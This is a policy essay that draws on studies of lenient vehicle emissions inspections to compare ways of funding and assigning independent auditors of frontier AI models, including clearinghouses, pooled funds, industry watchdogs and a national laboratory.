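Drivers in New York State choose the garage that tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when researchers studied the system, so garages can attract drivers by testing leniently but not by offering a discount. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and losing a driver may also cost the garage repair work worth far more than the test.

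Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 sites from 2007 to 2010. After adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage, they found that each extra competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. This effect is small. Given the average pass rate of 93%, about one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed would pass if a site had one more competitor nearby.

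Garages cluster in busy areas, which may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Bennett and colleagues used several comparisons to deal with this:

- Some sites test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when more garages were nearby.
- Mechanics could cheat more easily on cars from model year 2000 or earlier, because the test allowed more of the car's self-checks to be incomplete. Competition went with higher pass rates for these cars but had almost no effect on newer ones.
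- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition did not raise the pass rate for their cars either.

These comparisons make competition for customers the most likely explanation. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove it, because garage owners chose where to open.

Individual inspectors had little to gain directly from leniency, since almost all earned an hourly wage and bribes seem to have been rare. It therefore probably came from the garages' wish to keep customers. Official checks did not eliminate it. New York audited garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010, sometimes undercover, and revoked 66 licences.

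*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. The study used more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. In 13 areas, the government had invited bids specifically to add a competitor. The researchers followed the same cars and companies before and after the competitor arrived, so fixed differences between busy and quiet areas don't affect the comparison.

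When a competitor entered, the overall pass rate at existing companies rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part rose from 90% to about 95%, so these companies rejected half as many polluting cars as before. Nearby monitoring stations also recorded about 20% more air pollution. The government had added competitors mainly where vehicle numbers were growing, so extra traffic might account for some of that increase.

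The effect was largest when a company gained its first competitor, and further competitors added little. This could explain the small effect in New York, where many garages already had rivals nearby. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, Chile, they found almost no effect, even though there was other evidence of misconduct. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (2022), a study of 22.5 million Swedish tests, found that competition increased leniency even though Sweden had designed its inspection market to discourage it.

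Chilean drivers paid for their inspections both before and after the newcomer arrived, but afterwards they could go elsewhere. Choosing the inspector therefore seems to matter more than paying for the inspection. This is consistent with the case of the FDA, which drug companies fund but cannot leave for another regulator. Barahona and colleagues recommend having one inspection company per area or assigning drivers to stations. Similarly, under the EU's new rule for some high-risk AI systems, the Commission chooses the assessor but the developer still pays.

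Safety inspections in Chile became more lenient too, by about 5 percentage points, even though drivers have their own reasons to want to know about bad brakes. Accidents did not measurably increase. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers may have learned about the faults anyway and repaired them or driven more carefully. An AI tester could similarly privately warn a developer about a fault and leave it out of the official report.

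A tester can also gain customers through a reputation for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors in Gujarat known for accurate reports charged higher prices. But under the old system, auditors still misreported more than a quarter of their readings. The reward for accuracy is likely to be stronger where the client needs to convince a sceptical buyer than where the client only needs a certificate.

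### Back-checking an AI test

An engineering college in Gujarat could return to the same chimney, take another sample with the same equipment and compare it with a legal limit. Standards for AI testing are less settled. Two competent teams may write different prompts, allow different numbers of attempts and reach different conclusions about the same model, even if neither understates what it finds. A team repeating another's test also needs the exact version of the model that the first team used.

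Some kinds of softening are easier to find than others. If the first team kept a full record of its test, a second team could use it to check, without running the model, whether the report described the results fairly. Repeating the test would expose invented results. But a tester who chose a weak test would pass both checks, and only a team that designed its own test would be likely to notice.

Suppose an authority back-checks a random 10% of AI test reports and catches 90% of the softened ones it checks. The chance of catching any one softened report is then 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%. In the earlier model, honesty cost the tester €250,000 in expected income and exposure cost it €2 million, so the break-even chance of being caught was 12.5%. At 9%, the expected cost of softening is €180,000, so the tester would be €70,000 better off on average by softening the report.

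The authority could close the gap by checking about 14% of reports, or by keeping the rate at 10% and raising the loss from exposure to about €2.8 million. Checking 20%, as in Gujarat, would raise the chance of detection to 18%, well above the break-even figure. With pooled payment, the original 9% chance of detection would be more than enough.

A tester that softened ten reports would have about a 61% chance of being caught at least once, but it would also have protected its business with up to ten clients. Repeated softening would still be profitable unless the penalty grew with the number of softened reports.

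Honest disagreement between testers makes heavy penalties harder to justify. Suppose ten of 100 reports are softened, and a back-check catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of honest reports. If the authority checks ten reports at random, it will on average catch 0.9 softened reports and wrongly flag 0.45 honest ones, so a third of the accused testers would be innocent. Emissions readings also vary from day to day, so the researchers in Gujarat averaged the differences across nine pollutants before setting an auditor's pay.

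An AI authority could similarly look for testers whose reports are consistently milder than the repeat tests, and for suspicious clustering of results, as in Gujarat. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of car emissions results dropped sharply at the legal threshold. If a rule allowed a model to succeed at a dangerous task in up to 20% of attempts, and many reports gave figures of 18% or 19%, somebody should examine the records. Both methods need many reports. A single audit team in Gujarat could cover up to 15 plants a year, whereas a tester of the most advanced AI models might write only a few reports.

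Random assignment also requires enough testers to choose from. The Gujarat study involved 42 audit firms in its first year, and more firms volunteered than it needed. The colleges that did the back-checks never competed for the same plants. Few independent testers have access to unreleased AI models, and a back-checker may depend on the same developer for access to its next model. An outside body, perhaps like the AI evaluation clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed, would have to choose the testing team, and developers would have to admit whichever team it chose.

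The pollution control board could also act on the auditors' reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. It usually ordered a disconnection or threatened closure when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but seldom for small violations, which probably explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. CAISI has no such power, so a developer could receive an accurate and damaging report from it and release the model unchanged.

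## Proposals for funding AI testing without dependence

Under a plan that the Federation of American Scientists published in September 2026, AI developers would pay for audits of their models but could not choose the auditors. A federal clearinghouse would collect the money and assign the work. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly under a similar arrangement, but the factories there had to accept the auditors they were given, whereas AI developers could stay out of the clearinghouse.

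How well a funding plan protects a tester's independence depends on who pays, who chooses the tester, who sees the results, and who can dismiss a tester whose findings are unwelcome. Plans with the same funding source can differ on the other three.

### The clearinghouse

The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign one to each audit. Developers therefore could not choose the most lenient auditor, and auditors would not need to please developers to get more work. The clearinghouse would also help new auditing firms enter the field, which matters because assignment achieves little if only two firms are qualified.

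The clearinghouse would still need developers to stay. If six developers each paid $10 million a year and one left after a harsh audit, the clearinghouse would lose a sixth of its fee income. The staff who assign auditors would notice the loss, even if the auditors barely did, and could start giving the strictest auditors less work. Back-checks might miss this if the more lenient auditors reported accurately on easier tests. To detect it, an outsider would have to compare how much work strict and lenient auditors received.

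Opting out also affects which models get audited. A developer that is confident in its model has good reason to join, while one that suspects a serious fault can hire its own auditor or none. This would matter less if customers treated a missing audit as a warning. Governments could encourage that as buyers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that they require audits of the advanced AI they buy, especially for health and defence. A developer that wanted those contracts would then have a strong reason to stay in the clearinghouse.

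The Federation favours having agencies oversee private auditors partly because of two Supreme Court rulings. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court ended the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent of the White House. The Federation argues that such rulings will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies, and that Congress should therefore ensure that agencies can at least oversee private auditors.

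This argument is more convincing about dismissal than about expertise. A ruling about how judges read laws does not stop an agency from measuring whether a model can write malware, and Congress can avoid much of the problem by specifying what the agency may demand. But technical staff have little protection if the president can dismiss their agency's leaders over an unwelcome report.

The clearinghouse would be a federal body too, so a president who could replace its head could influence which auditors it accredits and assigns. But the private auditors would keep their jobs, and a White House that wanted softer reports would have to pressure several firms instead of one office. Congress could reduce the risk further by requiring the clearinghouse to draw each auditor at random from a published list.

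### A watchdog modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. It and its predecessors have relied on people from the industry to write rules, inspect firms and expel offenders, as the Cato Institute explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, so their firms cannot leave to avoid inspection and continue trading.

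The idea of copying FINRA for AI spread quickly in 2026. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recalls proposing it in April and seeing Google adopt it in June. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, published a version on 14 July. Three days later, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes the model as a middle option between free markets and direct government control.

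Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would pay for the watchdog's staff and computing, a board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the federal government would oversee the watchdog. The administration's watchdog would have reported to the SEC, but its funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were all unclear, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2026).

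If the AI industry funded its watchdog, the watchdog would depend on each company far more than FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms, depends on a broker. Six AI companies paying equal shares would each supply about 17% of the budget, more than both benchmarks for audit clients that Brundage and colleagues mention. A law compelling the companies to join and pay would make this share much less dangerous, as compulsory payment does for the drug regulator.

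The federal plan then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support within the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were instead planning a body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were undecided.

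Without the SEC's role, the arrangement would lose most of what protects FINRA from its members, since nobody outside the industry could overrule a weak standard or stop a company from leaving. With three equal members, each would supply a third of the money. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

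Rival developers have the expertise to judge one another, and each would benefit if the body caught a competitor about to release something dangerous. President Trump made a similar point in September after meeting the companies' leaders, telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But a company that demands a strict test for a rival's model may later face the same test, so all of them benefit from lenient standards. They might also benefit from tests so expensive that smaller competitors could not afford them.

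The September meeting produced a voluntary accord that includes independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the signatories accepted the year-end deadline for hiring external auditors. They will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. For now, the leading American developers will hire their auditors directly.

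### Pooled funds

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading developers each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million, based on the paper's cited spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and move them to other companies after a set period.

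With a fixed percentage, the fund doesn't have to negotiate its budget every year, and its income grows as the companies build more. However, Koivula and Tlaie rely on the companies to start the fund, and want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, to bring the founders together and provide the initial money. A company could refuse to join or stop paying, as it could with the clearinghouse.

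Kalkar and colleagues would compel companies to pay. Their November 2026 paper is about independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. They borrow from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies and collects a compulsory fee from the companies those auditors examine. Their fund would work as follows:

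1. Companies pay in advance, on a scale that reflects how much evaluation their systems are likely to need.
2. Evaluators bid for each job with a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
3. A committee discards technically inadequate plans, compares the price of the rest, and spreads the work among qualified evaluators.
4. The fund pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.
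5. A separately governed oversight body reviews some of the finished evaluations and can withdraw an evaluator's licence.

A company could object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it could not choose the replacement. The committee would consider earlier quality reviews, so careful evaluators should get more work. This resembles the accuracy payments in Gujarat, except that reviewers would have no chimney reading to compare an AI evaluation with. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto.

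The company and the oversight body would both receive the full report, so the company could not suppress it. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. A hospital would therefore learn that a model had failed, but might not have enough detail to judge whether the failure mattered for its own use. Kalkar and colleagues would partly address this by giving organisations that deploy a model the findings relevant to their own systems.

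The plan requires several institutions that do not yet exist, and companies would still lobby over the fee. Congress would need to avoid giving them a regular chance to bargain over the evaluators' working conditions, like the one drug companies have to bargain over review deadlines. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget and fees.

State laws have so far created demand for auditors without changing how companies pay them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to have a yearly independent audit. California passed a law in September 2026 to license verification organisations, but developers need not use them. Neither law creates a pooled fund, according to a summary by Kalkar and colleagues. Illinois requires auditors to be "financially independent" of the developers. If that phrase allows ordinary audit fees,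 the Illinois law will mainly lead developers to hire more auditors directly.

### A national laboratory

Congress could instead pay for the testing. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that a government agency pays for and an outside organisation runs. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, is one example. The Commerce Department would sponsor the AI laboratory and select its operator.

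The arrangement would help with recruitment because an outside operator can pay more than the civil service. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times that limit. A prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full laboratory, the Federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, 13 times what CAISI gets.

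Because the laboratory would be publicly funded, it would lose no fees by criticising a model. Its staff would work for the operator, so the president could not simply dismiss them. But the Commerce Department could decline to renew the operator's contract, and Congress could cut the laboratory's budget. The Federation cites advice that a sponsor should set a laboratory's goals and let its scientists choose the methods. It also notes that closer supervision of the Energy Department's laboratories led to complaints of micromanagement.

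The laboratory's other duties are a bigger problem, because it would both evaluate the security of AI models and help promote American AI exports. A report that an American model is easy to hijack would serve the first aim but damage the second. The Federation would probably reply that foreign customers want American models that have been properly tested. This is true over several years, but an official trying to close a large sale next month would still worry about a bad report.

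Company money could also return through donations. The Federation mentions a possible foundation that would collect private and philanthropic donations for NIST, CAISI's parent body. If AI developers gave to it, the foundation would need to ensure that their money didn't fund the people who test their models.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who could end the tester's work |
|---|---|---|---|
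| Direct hiring | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, or developers by leaving it |
| Hassabis's watchdog | The industry | The watchdog, under federal oversight | The watchdog or the government |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers by agreement, and perhaps charities | The fund | The fund, or developers by ceasing to pay |
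| Compulsory pooled fund | Companies, by law | The fund's committee | The oversight body |
| National AI Laboratory | Taxpayers | The Commerce Department selects the operator | The Commerce Department or Congress |

### Shares, jobs and disclosure

These ways of paying a tester don't affect what its employees own or where they hope to work next. Brundage and colleagues propose barring people with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit, requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between AI companies and auditing firms in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor.

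AEF-1, a December 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Under its shareholding rule, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, people should take no part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

If a rule barred only lead auditors from holding shares in the developer, an engineer with €400,000 of those shares could still write the prompts and decide which odd results to pursue. A report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost that engineer €20,000. A rule covering everyone on the audit would prevent this conflict, but Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually cannot sell their shares for some time. The wider rule would therefore exclude many of the people who know most about how these models fail.

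An auditing firm can also earn money by selling other services to the client it audits. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and failed to act on signs of fraud. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore forbid evaluators from selling advice or repair work to the companies they evaluate.

Disclosure is the least demanding of these rules. It lets a clearinghouse choose another evaluator, lets a journalist ask awkward questions, and may discourage people from acquiring ties they would be embarrassed to publish, but it doesn't remove the incentive. A hospital that learns a report's author gets 40% of its income from the developer knows to be careful, but it still doesn't know whether the model's true failure rate is 1% or 3%. Disclosure also helps little when every qualified evaluator has the same tie, because the reader has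 nobody better to turn to.

Brundage's paper has several co-authors who work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain from greater demand for audits. The paper lists their affiliations, so readers can allow for this interest, but the affiliations don't show whether people without it would have recommended something different.

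### When a developer withholds evidence

Even an honest, well-paid evaluator with no conflicts of interest can produce a misleading report if the developer withholds information. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose making "insufficient evidence" a valid finding. The evaluator would state separately what passed, what failed and what it could not assess because information was missing.

Suppose an evaluator plans ten tests, the developer provides what is needed for only six, and the model passes all six. The evaluator could truthfully report that the model "passed every test we ran", and the developer would have gained by withholding what the other four required. Under the proposed rule, the evaluator would report that the model passed six tests and could not be assessed on the other four.

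The evaluator would record its plan before testing began, so it could not quietly drop those four tests. If it needed more information, it would log the request and the reason. A developer that objected would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. Without this procedure, a timid evaluator could misuse the rule by declaring the evidence insufficient to avoid failing an important client. Kalkar and colleagues insist that such a finding be well supported.

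The rule also needs consequences for missing evidence. If a developer may release a model after a finding of insufficient evidence but not after a failure, it has a reason to withhold any evidence that would reveal a serious fault. Where a pass is required, a regulator could prevent this by delaying release until the evidence is supplied. The developer would then have a reason to supply it quickly.

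To address a related problem, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how far an auditor had to rely on the company's word. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The researchers think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Even a well-funded audit with good access therefore involves some trust in the company.

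### A serious flaw one week before release

Suppose a developer pays €1 million for an evaluation of its new model. A week before release, the evaluators find that the model can break into a common type of hospital server with almost no guidance. A one-month delay would cost the developer €30 million in sales. These figures are invented to show where pressure arises.

Suppose evaluators hired directly by a developer find a flaw in its model. They tell the developer the same day, and engineers who know the model well start on a repair. This speed is a real advantage. But once the engineers have a patch, a manager asks the evaluators to describe the flaw as "mitigated" before anyone has had time to test the patch properly.

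If refusing to soften a report adds 25 percentage points to the chance of losing a client worth €1 million a year for five years, it costs the evaluators' firm €1.25 million in expected income. If exposure of a softened report would cost the firm €2 million, as in the earlier model, refusing is the better financial choice only when the chance of exposure is more than 62.5%. The contract may also let the developer decide what to publish. Kalkar and colleagues report that there is already tension over publication around the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed.

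Under pooled payment with assignment, the developer paid its €1 million into a compulsory fund months ago and cannot get it back. The oversight body and the developer both receive the full report. The evaluators gain nothing by writing "mitigated", and the fund's reserve can pay for another team to test the patch.

The developer still stands to lose €30 million, so it will probably dispute the finding, perhaps sincerely. A panel of other evaluators would consider the dispute, which might take more than a week. Under the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, an evaluation is only evidence, and regulators or courts decide how to act on it. Unless a law lets a regulator or court delay the release, the model could go on sale before the panel reaches a decision.

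Assigning an evaluator could also take several weeks of bids, security checks and arguments about access, and leading developers release a new model about every two months. A fund could avoid most of this delay by assigning each developer an evaluator for a year and then rotating the evaluators. During that year, the evaluator might grow closer to the developer's staff than one assigned to test a single model would.

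Under **full public funding**, taxpayers pay the €1 million and the evaluators are government employees, who lose no income by reporting the flaw. They can immediately warn the agency that protects hospitals, and they may know from secret intelligence whether anyone is preparing such an attack. If access is voluntary, as it is for CAISI, they may worry that the developer will withhold its next model.

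Politicians may also want to influence the report. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes informal reporting to the White House at CAISI, and a similar arrangement might give them a way to do so. The White House could tone down the finding to help a favoured company, or exaggerate it to punish one that had fallen out with the president. When the government intervened over models from Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2026, both companies called its moves excessive for the safety problems officials had found. The companies had an interest in saying so, but outsiders could not easily judge who was right without published results.

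The other weakness of public testing is limited capacity. If six developers each released a model every two months, evaluating all of them at €1 million each would cost €36 million a year. CAISI's budget would cover about a quarter of that. Six contributions of the size Koivula and Tlaie suggest would bring in $60 million to $300 million, which is more than enough. Under direct hiring, developers decide how many evaluations to buy. All three arrangements also compete for the same small group of specialists, and more funding will not quickly increase their number.

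In this case, who has the authority to delay the release could matter more than who paid for the evaluation. President Trump's June order on AI testing states that it creates no mandatory licensing requirement (Fortune, 2026). The government does have other means of restricting models. Export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models that month. But the government used these means case by case, and developers complained that they could not predict what it would do.

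A law could instead require a fixed pause of, say, 14 days after any serious finding, long enough for a second team to test the patch. At €30 million a month, the pause would cost this developer about €14 million, or 14 times the evaluators' fee. The developer would then have a much stronger reason to persuade the evaluators not to call the flaw serious, so a government that introduced such a pause would be unwise to let developers keep choosing and paying their own evaluators.
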